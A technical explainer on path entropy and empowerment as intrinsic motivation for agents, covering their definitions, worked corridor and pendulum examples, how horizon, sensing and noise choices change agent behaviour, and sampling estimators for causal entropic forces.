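# Estimating path entropy and empowerment, and how the estimator shapes the agent's behaviour

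## What path entropy and empowerment measure

Path entropy and empowerment both measure how many futures are open to an agent from its current state. Path entropy measures the spread of possible trajectories over a fixed time. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of actions can determine what it will later sense. Both come from information theory, and neither refers to a goal, task or reward.

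Researchers have nonetheless reported behaviour that looks goal-directed from agents that only move towards states where path entropy or empowerment is high. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) reported pole balancing, tool use and cooperation from a force that pushes a system towards higher path entropy. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) studied a pole on a cart with empowerment as the only utility, and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) described "seemingly goal-driven behavior" in similar control problems. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made the more ambitious claim that agents trained in Crafter, a survival game with crafting, gathering and fighting, learn early in training to use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

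Researchers can compute path entropy and empowerment exactly in a grid world with a few dozen cells. They can't do this for a swinging pole or a survival game, so they use an estimator, and the agent tries to increase the estimate. A report that "maximising empowerment produces house building" is therefore about one estimator of empowerment. Whether an agent would still build houses if it used the exact value depends on what empowerment itself measures.

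### Entropy, information and capacity

Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, is the average surprise at the outcome of a random variable $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and $k$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of $\log_2 k$ bits. Some authors use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

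Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The quantity is symmetric, so $H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$ gives the same number.

Now let $X$ be a signal that a sender puts into a noisy channel and $Y$ what comes out at the other end. The mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best possible use:

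$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

### Path entropy

Path entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories that start from a given state and last a fixed time. Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote it for a physical system as

$$S_c(x(0),\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where $\tau$ is the horizon, the length of time over which futures count, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the unit. The integral runs over every path the system could take. For an agent that moves in discrete steps it becomes an ordinary sum, and if the next state depends only on the present one, the sum splits into one entropy per step:

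$$H(S_1,\dots,S_T\mid s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t)\big]$$

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) uses a related sum. It weights the entropy of the actions and the entropy of the resulting states separately, and discounts later steps instead of stopping at a fixed one.

Path entropy is zero if only one trajectory is possible, so something has to make the trajectories vary. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's physical systems, the variation comes from random kicks from a heat bath. For an artificial agent, it usually comes from actions that the estimator samples at random when it simulates the future. Path entropy is therefore undefined until someone specifies how the agent acts in the simulated future.

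### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment as a utility function meant to apply to any organism. The organism was supposed to be able to evaluate it from its own surroundings, without a long history or a map of the world. The paper's slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and its examples were money, status among chimpanzees, and mobility in the board game Othello, where players do well to keep many legal moves available. Each is valuable because it lets its holder do many different things later.

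They treated the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions, the output is the sensor reading after the last of them, and empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n\mid s)$$

An agent that steers by empowerment needs a value for each state $s$, because it cannot choose where to go from a single number for the agent as a whole. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls this state-conditioned version context-dependent empowerment.

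Only differences that the agent can sense add to its empowerment. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which has two outcomes for somebody who feels their hands but one for somebody who looks only at the page. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has zero empowerment. So does a dead agent, assuming every action has the same effect after death. Path entropy also falls to zero in a state that allows only one continuation. Both definitions therefore include some aversion to death, provided the horizon is long enough to include the death.

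In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable sensor states (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). Each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so $H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)$ is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. That entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can always choose its sequences to make them equally likely. On an infinite grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues obtained $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ bits, which corresponds to 5 reachable cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. In a ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells).

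When outcomes are noisy, the count is an effective number of outcomes, because those that overlap are not treated as fully separate. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi whose moves go wrong a fifth of the time. The values ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 fully distinguishable outcomes.

Path entropy and empowerment differ most in how noise affects them. Suppose an agent picks left, stay or right at random. If its controls are disconnected and a die picks the same moves with the same probabilities, the distribution over trajectories doesn't change, so path entropy stays the same. Empowerment drops to zero because the agent's actions no longer carry any information about the outcome.

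### Five cells in a row

A small example gives exact values for checking any estimator. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Its three actions are left, stay and right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. It senses only its own position.

In this corridor, two-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in two steps. From the centre, cell 3, the agent can reach all five cells, so the value is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. From cell 1 it can reach cells 1, 2 and 3, which gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. With four steps it can reach every cell from either starting point, so four-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at both.

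Path entropy takes slightly more work. Let the agent choose each action with probability one third, and count paths through cells. From an inner cell the three actions lead to three different cells, so a step contributes $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. At an end, two of the three actions leave the agent in place, and the step has outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. That contributes 0.918 bits, exactly two thirds of a bit less. So the path entropy over $T$ steps is

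$$T\log_2 3 \;-\; \tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(\text{agent is at an end at time } t)$$

An agent that starts in the centre is at an end with probability 0 at times 0 and 1, 2/9 at time 2 and 8/27 at time 3. Over two steps it loses nothing, leaving $2\times1.585 = 3.17$ bits. Over four steps the probabilities add up to 14/27, leaving $6.34 - 0.35 = 5.99$ bits. For an agent that starts at an end, the four probabilities are 1, 2/3, 5/9 and 13/27, leaving $3.17 - 1.11 = 2.06$ bits over two steps and $6.34 - 1.80 = 4.54$ bits over four.

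| Starting cell | Empowerment, 2 steps | Empowerment, 4 steps | Path entropy, 2 steps | Path entropy, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (end) | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 4.54 |
| 2 or 4 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.95 | 5.65 |
| 3 (centre) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 3.17 | 5.99 |

At two steps, both measures are highest at the centre. At four steps, path entropy is still highest there, but empowerment is the same everywhere. This is because empowerment, as defined here, depends only on where the agent can be at the last step, and after four steps a start at the wall no longer restricts that. Path entropy includes every step, so a longer horizon does not restore the variety an agent loses in its first moves beside the wall.

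The path entropies also depend on what counts as a path. If a path includes the actions as well as the cells, a push against the wall creates a separate path even though the agent doesn't move. Every step then contributes 1.585 bits in every cell, so path entropy no longer ranks the cells. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count actions, but they avoid this problem in their own grid world by giving the agent fewer available actions next to a wall.

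### Scoring a state and acting on the score

Most of these agents use two different rules for choosing actions. The probing distribution is a distribution over action sequences that is used only to score a state. The behaviour policy determines how the agent actually moves. In the corridor, a common behaviour policy would be the greedy one, which moves the agent to the highest-scoring cell one step away. With two-step empowerment as the score, this agent walks to cell 3 and then chooses "stay" forever, without using any of the five options it has there.

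Klyubin and colleagues (2008) describe the scoring step as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Salge and colleagues likewise distinguish the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity from the one an empowerment-driven agent uses to act. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) builds this distinction into its notation by dividing the imagined future into two stretches of actions. The agent selects the first stretch because of where it leads. The maximisation for empowerment runs over the second, which the agent need never carry out.

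*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between being in control and exerting control. A hiker who climbs to a summit with many trails leading down, and stays there, is in control, while one who sets off down a trail is exerting control. The paper calls the first potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is a property of the state, and is the capacity over all allowed behaviour. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular set of behaviours achieves, and it can never exceed potential empowerment. An algorithm that raises effective empowerment teaches an agent a varied repertoire, but does not by itself direct the agent to any particular state.

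The exception is the agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, which maximises the entropy of the paths its own policy generates and so follows the same policy it scores. It keeps moving where the greedy corridor agent would freeze, and estimation error does not cause this difference in behaviour.

The behaviours in the empowerment formula can also be either open-loop, where the agent fixes a list of actions in advance, or closed-loop, where its actions may respond to what happens on the way. The 2005 definition is open-loop. Both 2026 papers replace the list with skills, which are small policies that react to the current state, and replace the fixed final step with a random stopping time. Feedback can raise empowerment in a noisy world, but it would make no difference in the corridor, where nothing unexpected happens. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios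 and to require considerable extra computation.

### Why larger worlds defeat exact calculation

The first obstacle is the number of action sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon. The corridor has 9 sequences of two steps, 81 of four and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Crafter has 17 actions, so it has about two trillion sequences of ten steps. In a deterministic world, one can count reachable states instead of listing every sequence, but in a noisy world the capacity formula requires the distribution of outcomes for each sequence, and then a search for the best way to mix the sequences. The iterative Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does that search when the table of outcomes is small enough to write down. The agent needs the answer for every state it might move to, not just the one it occupies.

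Estimating empowerment also requires the outcome probabilities, which early studies assumed the experimenter knew. Jung and colleagues instead had the agent learn a model of its world as it went along, so errors in the model become errors in the score.

Path entropy requires the probability of each trajectory, though not a search for the best probing distribution. In a grid, one can compute this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. In a continuous system, each trajectory is a curve, and its probability is a density over a space of curves. Sampled curves never repeat, so one can't estimate the density by counting how often each curve occurs. Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition also requires integrating over everything the environment might do during the trajectory.

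Empowerment has a further problem in continuous state spaces. If the dynamics are deterministic, nearly every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, and with unlimited precision all of these states count as different. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment then takes its maximum value everywhere, so it cannot be used to rank states. They add a small amount of random noise to the simulation so that neighbouring outcomes overlap. The resulting empowerment values depend partly on how much noise they chose.

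### Bias, variance and lower bounds

Bias and variance describe an estimator's error. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average output and the true value. Variance measures how widely the output scatters around that average across repeated estimates with fresh samples. Suppose we sample four trajectories from the centre of the corridor and treat their observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Four samples can show at most four different paths, so the estimate of two-step path entropy cannot exceed 2 bits, although the true value is 3.17 bits. Averaging more of these four-sample estimates would reduce the scatter of the average but not the bias.

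The greedy agent only compares neighbouring states, so even a large bias doesn't change its behaviour if it lowers every score by the same amount. Errors alter its behaviour only when they differ between states. Variance matters most where the true scores are nearly equal. In the corridor at four steps, for example, empowerment is level, so sampling noise alone would decide each move.

Many estimators of empowerment aim at a lower bound, a quantity that cannot exceed the true value. The simplest comes straight from the definition. Capacity is a maximum over probing distributions, so the mutual information under any one of them is at most the capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to the agent's current policy and refers to the result as on-policy empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues likewise note that an incomplete search for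 the best skills yields a lower bound. (A finite sample can still push an individual estimate of such a bound above the truth.)

Estimates that are valid lower bounds can still rank states wrongly. In the corridor example with four steps, if an estimator skips the maximisation and uses uniformly random actions, the entropy of the final cell is 2.31 bits when the agent starts in the centre and 1.81 bits when it starts at an end. Both are lower bounds on the true empowerment of 2.32 bits, but the second is half a bit too low because random actions seldom carry the agent from one wall to the other. A greedy agent using these scores walks to the middle of the corridor and stays there, although its four-step empowerment is the same in every cell.

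## Choosing the horizon, the sensed variables and the noise level

Before estimating empowerment, a researcher has to decide how far ahead the agent looks, which variables make up the outcome, how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different, and whether the imagined actions may respond to events. These decisions are part of the definition of empowerment, so two researchers who estimate it without error can still build agents that behave in opposite ways. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring empowerment per joule of energy, and they accept comparisons between capacity figures only if the noise or coarse-graining, the horizon and the reset rule are stated.

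### Horizon

With a horizon of one step, the corridor agent can reach two cells if it starts at an end and three if it starts anywhere else, so cells 2, 3 and 4 tie. With a horizon of two steps it prefers the centre, but with four steps it no longer does.

Salge and colleagues show the same progression in the ten-by-ten maze. Their one-step map depends only on the walls beside the agent, so a cell in a small room scores the same as one in an open field if the room's walls lie just beyond the agent's next move. At longer horizons, the map starts to show how central each cell is. With 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, and the map would be flat at $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. They use the term "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this situation, in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Too much sensing also flattens the map. If the agent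 could sense every action it had ever taken, each action sequence would produce a different outcome, and every state would score the logarithm of the number of sequences.

A short horizon has the opposite fault, because anything beyond it has no effect on the agent's empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe work by Anthony and colleagues on a grid world where the agent can push a box. Empowerment there tracked a global property, how close a state is to all the others, but this relationship did not hold where the box was too far away to reach within the horizon.

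Path entropy doesn't saturate in this way. In the corridor, it is higher at the centre than at an end by 1.11 bits at two steps and 1.46 at four, and the difference approaches 1.6 bits as the horizon grows. But the total grows by about 1.3 bits per step, so at 100 steps an estimator would have to detect a difference of 1.6 bits in a quantity of more than 130. A long horizon therefore preserves the preference for the centre but makes it harder to measure.

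Empowerment can also remain higher at the centre than at an end if the outcome is the whole list of cells visited. Over four steps, the corridor agent can produce 69 different lists from the centre (6.11 bits) and 35 from an end (5.13 bits). Choosing a horizon therefore means choosing how many actions to include, how many observations to include, and how long to wait between them. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), earlier work recovered several existing descriptions of control in dynamical systems by varying just these lengths.

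### The pendulum maps

Salge and colleagues also mapped the empowerment of a simple motorised pendulum. The state is an angle and an angular velocity, and each action is an acceleration applied for one time step. They varied the length of the time step and the power limit, which is the largest average squared action allowed. A longer time step extends the look-ahead.

The greedy controller tried five accelerations at each moment and chose the one leading to the highest empowerment score. It typically swung the pendulum up and brought it to rest upright. With other settings, the pendulum kept oscillating or stayed at the bottom. The upright position scored highly on every map, while the bottom scored poorly when power was low. With a time step of 0.7, raising the power produced a new ridge of high empowerment around the bottom, and the pendulum then stayed there.

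The reversal comes from how capacity adds up. Salge and colleagues treated the pendulum near each state as a linear system with Gaussian noise, which splits into independent channels:

$$C=\max_{P_1+P_2\le P}\;\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+g_iP_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain of channel $i$, meaning how strongly actions move the pendulum in that direction compared with the noise, and $P_i$ is the share of the power that the channel gets. Suppose one state has gains of 10 and 0.1 and another has gains of 4 and 4. With a power of 1, the first state has an empowerment of 1.73 bits and the second 1.58. With a power of 4, the first has 2.68 bits and the second 3.17. When power is low, it is best to put it all into the strongest channel, but a second usable channel adds more empowerment as the power increases.

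Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent with a strong motor can wait at the bottom because it can get anywhere from there without careful manoeuvring. If so, the objective itself would lead the agent to hang still. The maps are not enough to confirm this, because a longer time step lets the agent look further ahead but also makes the linear approximation worse, and either effect could change the map. The power limit is a mathematical convenience. A real motor has a hard maximum, which Salge and colleagues thought more natural, but they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity under such a limit.

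The swing-up also depends on the pendulum's momentum. The controller always picks the best available next state, but empowerment still falls during parts of the swing because a moving pendulum can't hold its position. Momentum carries it through the low-empowerment region to a better one. A greedy agent in a maze can stand still, so it stops at the first local peak. The shortest horizon that works therefore depends on whether the agent can stay where it is.

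### Noise level and infinite capacity

Suppose an agent chooses a real number $A$ and then senses $S' = A + Z$, where $Z$ is Gaussian noise with variance $N$. The information that the action carries is $h(S')-h(Z)$, where $h$ is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. If the average squared action can't exceed $P$, then the variance of $S'$ can't exceed $P+N$. A Gaussian has the highest differential entropy for a given variance, so the capacity is

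$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e(P+N)\big)-\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi eN)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac PN\right)$$

The fraction $P/N$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. With $P=1$, the capacity is 0.5 bits at a noise variance of 1, 3.33 bits at 0.01 and 9.97 bits at one millionth. It grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because without noise an agent could encode any amount of information in the digits of a single action. An unlimited power budget would also make the capacity infinite.

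Only the ratio of power to noise variance matters, so reducing the noise variance tenfold has the same effect as raising the power tenfold. The same holds for the pendulum formula if the noise is equal in every channel. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking of two pendulum states by making the simulated sensor more precise, without changing the motor.

One remedy, used by Jung and colleagues, is to add noise to the simulation. Two outcomes then count as different to the extent that the gap between them exceeds the width of the noise. With several sensed variables, the noise also determines how much a difference in one counts relative to a difference in another. If the noise on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity is equal, a difference of one radian counts as much as a difference of one radian per second.

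Binning divides the continuous range into intervals and counts each interval as one outcome. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with its position rounded to the nearest integer. At 1.0, a step left, a step right and standing still all give a reading of 1, so one-step empowerment is zero. At 1.5, the agent can produce a reading of 1 or 2, so its empowerment is one bit. A greedy agent would therefore settle on the boundary between two bins, although the line is the same everywhere. This preference is correct if the agent's real sensor rounds to integers, but otherwise it is an artefact of the binning. Finer bins reduce the artefact, but very fine bins give every action its own outcome, which makes empowerment the same everywhere.

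Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, replace capacity with differential entropy. Their argument starts by adding a very small amount of noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the same in every state. Capacity is then approximately

$$\max_{p(a)} h(S') - \ln\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

The second term goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, but it is the same for every state, so dropping it doesn't change how the states rank. The first term is largest when the agent spreads its outcomes evenly over everything it can reach, so the score is the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set. For a vehicle among obstacles, that volume includes only what it can reach without a collision.

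This volume score implicitly assumes vanishing noise, although no noise level appears in it. In the pendulum formula, vanishing noise is equivalent to unlimited power, so the score ranks the state with gains of 4 and 4 higher. An agent with a noisy sensor or a weak motor might rank the two states the other way round. The score is also uninformative where the agent can reach only a line within a plane, because a line of any length has zero area and so scores minus infinity.

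Daubt and Redder sampled 150 control trajectories lasting one second. The score was the volume of the convex hull around the end positions, minus the volumes of the hulls around clusters of trajectories that had crashed. Only final position counts as an outcome, but a drone's initial velocity still affects its score, because at high speed fewer of its possible paths avoid the wall. For the horizon, they recommend the time the vehicle needs to stop from its maximum speed. A much shorter horizon gives little information about danger, and with a much longer one all the sampled trajectories may crash. If the vehicle can brake in time, that result is an artefact of the sampling, because a safe trajectory exists but random controls seldom produce it.

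Daubt and Redder multiplied a reward for approaching a target by $\log(c\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the collision-free volume and $c$ is a constant that sets how much room the agent needs for a positive reward. In a maze with a short narrow route and a longer wide one, an agent trained with this reward took the wide route, while one trained with only the target reward took the narrow route. A simulated drone reached its target on 82 of 100 maps without the empowerment term. With the term at its most cautious setting, the drone reached the target on 99 maps but took about a second longer to clear the obstacle. They ran no significance tests and didn't compare the method with other safety methods, so a plain penalty for flying close to walls might have worked as well.

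### Sensed variables

A box in a grid world can attract an agent, repel it or leave it indifferent, depending on whether the agent can push the box and sense its position. Salge and colleagues compare five-step empowerment maps for all four combinations. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment is higher near the box, since two paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not sense it, the map is flat. These two cases have the same physics and differ only in the sensed variables. A box that won't move lowers empowerment nearby because it is in the way, whether or not the agent can sense it. Researchers saw a similar dependence on the sensed variables in learned agents, in experiments with a simulated ant and a football game.

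Adding sensed variables can reward control over trivial details. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot chooses between two interfaces for a person. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The other lets the person reach any of four goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each of three steps, which gives $8^3$ distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits. With the useful interface, they can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment picks the switches, so the person can't reach any of their goals.

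These figures count whole trajectories, but the preference for the board remains if we count only final states. The person can leave the board in 64 configurations (6 bits), while the useful interface has five possible final states (2.32 bits). The preference reverses if the sensed outcome is only which goal, if any, the person has reached, because the board then scores zero.

The example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated random one-step environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no trivial details to control. They compared empowerment with goal revelation, which is how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from their trajectory. The two measures gave broadly similar rankings of states, but the same state ranked highest on both in only 57.8% of environments.

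Selecting the sensed variables is the obvious fix, and Salge and colleagues suggest it as a way to steer an agent. An agent that senses only its location, for example, will concentrate on moving about. But the designer has to know which differences matter, and by choosing only useful variables, the designer gives the agent part of its task, even though the formula contains no goal.

### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

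Open-loop empowerment undervalues places where control depends on correcting for disturbances. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) shows this in a grid world called Windy Bridge. A bridge three cells long, with deadly water on both sides, joins a cramped area on the left to a large open one on the right. With some probability, wind sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose.

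A large share of the fixed action lists end in the water, because the agent keeps following its list after the wind has pushed it off course. Open-loop empowerment is moderate on the left, falls towards the middle of the bridge and recovers only in the second half, so a greedy agent stays on the left. When Tiomkin and colleagues let the imagined actions depend on what the agent senses along the way, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, which gives a greedy agent a reason to cross. The two scores are identical without wind. Stronger wind lowers both, but the open-loop score falls faster. Feedback matters here because a single disturbance can be irreversible.

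Their measure, process empowerment, is the largest value of

$$I(S_{T+1}\,;\,S_1,\dots,S_T,\,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0)$$

over all policies that may react to past states and actions. The intermediate states appear alongside the actions, so the measure also counts what chance events reveal about the outcome. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and kept the definition because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

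For example, a gust might leave a weather vane pointing left or right at random, after which the agent can flip it or leave it alone. The agent controls the final direction completely if it has feedback, but not at all if it follows a fixed plan, because flipping a random direction gives another random direction. If the controls are disconnected, the vane stays wherever the gust left it.

| Measure (bits) | Agent can flip the vane | Controls disconnected |
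|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, final direction | 0 | 0 |
| Process empowerment | 1 | 1 |
| Directed information, all directions | 1 | 0 |

Process empowerment is a full bit for the powerless agent because the direction after the gust predicts the final direction. Some of the value that Tiomkin and colleagues computed on the bridge may also come from the wind rather than the agent's control.

Directed information avoids this error. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Capdepuy with using it to define closed-loop empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply it to the whole trajectory:

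$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t\,;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term measures only how much the actions improve a prediction of the next state when the earlier states are already known, so a gust that the agent only observes adds nothing. The maximum is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because the policies considered include fixed plans and the trajectory includes the final state.

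The directed-information formula, however, makes two changes. It allows feedback, and it treats every intermediate state as part of the outcome. In the vane example, the second change is enough to raise the score. Even an agent with a fixed plan scores one bit if the outcome includes the vane's direction both before and after the agent acts, because comparing the two shows whether the agent flipped it. A higher directed-information score is therefore evidence of a benefit from feedback only if the open-loop score it is compared with also covers the whole trajectory.

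## Estimating path entropy by sampling trajectories

The greedy corridor agent needs a path entropy for every neighbouring cell before it can choose one. Wissner-Gross and Freer found a shortcut for physical systems. They derived a formula for the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and the formula needs simulated futures only from the system's present state. They treat the result as a force that acts alongside gravity and collisions, and call it a causal entropic force:

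$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

Here $X_0$ is the present state and $\tau$ is the horizon. The constant $T_c$, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. The force acts only on chosen parts of the system, for example on a cart but not the pole hinged to it.

### From path entropy to equation 11

Wissner-Gross and Freer attach the forced parts to a heat bath at temperature $T_r$, which supplies the random kicks. At the start of each interval of length $\epsilon$, friction cancels a part's momentum and the bath gives the part a new random kick $f_j$, a force that stays constant until the next interval. The kicks are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $m_jk_BT_r/\epsilon^2$, where $m_j$ is the part's mass. The variance is the same wherever the system is. This is a version of Langevin dynamics, the standard model of a particle jostled by a fluid.

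The force on part $j$ comes from differentiating path entropy with respect to the part's starting position $q_j(0)$. The derivative of $\Pr\ln\Pr$ has two terms, $(\partial\Pr)\ln\Pr$ and $\partial\Pr$. The second term, summed over all paths, is the change in total probability, which is zero if the probabilities always add up to one. Wissner-Gross and Freer drop this term, arguing that paths leaving the allowed region have probability zero.

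The next step uses the Markov property, which means that each state depends only on the one before. A path's probability is then a product with one factor per interval, and only the first factor contains the starting position. During that first interval the part moves to

$$q_j(\epsilon)=q_j(0)+\frac{p_j(0)}{2m_j}\epsilon+\frac{f_j(0)+h_j(0)}{2m_j}\epsilon^2$$

where $p_j$ is momentum and $h_j$ collects the ordinary forces. The random part of this displacement is $f_j(0)\epsilon^2/2m_j$, a Gaussian with variance $k_BT_r\epsilon^2/4m_j$. Moving the start to the right changes the probability of a given end point just as moving the end point to the left would. Differentiating the Gaussian therefore gives

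$$\frac{\partial \Pr(x(\epsilon)\mid x(0))}{\partial q_j(0)}=\frac{2f_j(0)}{k_BT_r}\Pr(x(\epsilon)\mid x(0))$$

Putting this back into the derivative of the path entropy yields their equation 11:

$$F_j(X_0,\tau)=-\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\ln\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The integral is an average over random futures. Each future contributes its first push, multiplied by $-\ln\Pr$, the surprise of the path that followed. Suppose a particle can only be pushed right (+1) or left (−1), with equal probability. If the paths after a push to the right have an average surprise of 6 nats and those after a push to the left have 5, the average is $\tfrac12(6)-\tfrac12(5)=+0.5$, so the force points right. If the average surprise is the same for both directions, the force is zero.

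### The sampling procedure

Equation 11 contains an integral over all possible curves, but a simulation can approximate the average with a finite number $M$ of them, as follows.

1. Start $M$ copies of the system in its present state and simulate each for a time $\tau$ with fresh random pushes. Keep each copy's first push and its path.
2. Estimate the probability $\hat P_i$ of each path.
3. Multiply each first push by the estimated surprise of its path, and average:

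$$\hat F_j=\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\cdot\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_{j,i}(0)\,\big(-\ln\hat P_i\big)$$

4. Apply this force to the real system for a short time.
5. Discard the simulated futures and repeat from the new state.

The factor $\Pr$ in the integral doesn't appear in the sum because the simulation already produces likely paths more often. In the terms used so far, the random futures are the probing distribution and the force replaces a behaviour policy. Each application requires $M\tau/\epsilon$ simulated steps, so 200 paths of 100 steps require 20,000.

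The published article gives neither the value of $M$ nor the method for estimating $\hat P_i$. Wissner-Gross and Freer refer readers to a supplement for the details of the calculation. The sample sizes and density estimates below come from other people's versions of the calculation, and the original may have used different ones.

*Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) uses one of those versions to simulate crowds of agents. It compares each path with the average path before taking the logarithm, which subtracts the same constant from every weight. This reduces the sampling error without changing the exact force, because the expected push is zero. With 200 samples, the average push typically differs from zero by 7% of the size of a single push. A path of 100 steps with unit-variance noise has an average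 surprise of about 142 nats, so without the subtraction the error is about ten pushes. The subtraction leaves only the spread in surprise between paths, about 7 nats, and reduces the error to about half a push.

### Why long paths defeat density estimates

Step 2 is the difficult one. A path recorded at 20 moments is a point in a space with 20 dimensions for each variable in the system. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives $10^{20}$ bins for a single variable, and a histogram needs many more samples than bins. With 200 samples, almost every path would be alone in its bin. Each would get an estimated probability of 1/200 and therefore the same surprise, so the estimated force would be just the sampling error in the average push.

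An estimate from counting 200 sampled paths also can't exceed $\log_2 200=7.6$ bits. In the corridor, the exact path entropy from the centre passes this limit on the sixth step and keeps growing at longer horizons, while the estimate levels off.

Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2023) discuss the usual ways around this in *Path Weight Sampling*. Estimates based on the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbours avoid bins, but they depend on how one measures the distance between two trajectories and can become unreliable when the trajectories are long. Kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps up, has a similar problem with long trajectories, because narrow bumps hardly overlap and bumps wide enough to overlap blur the differences the estimate is meant to measure.

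Path weight sampling, the method of Reinhardt and colleagues, avoids density estimation altogether. Someone who simulates a system usually knows its transition probabilities, because the simulation uses them to generate each step. The program can therefore calculate the exact probability of each path as it goes along, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For path entropy, the estimate is

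$$\hat H=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln p\big(s^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid s^{(i)}_t\big)$$

This estimate is unbiased at any sample size. From the centre of the corridor, all nine two-step paths have probability 1/9, so a single sampled path gives exactly 3.17 bits. The estimate's scatter grows only with the square root of the path's length. For the 100-step Gaussian example above, 200 paths give the 142-nat total to within about half a nat.

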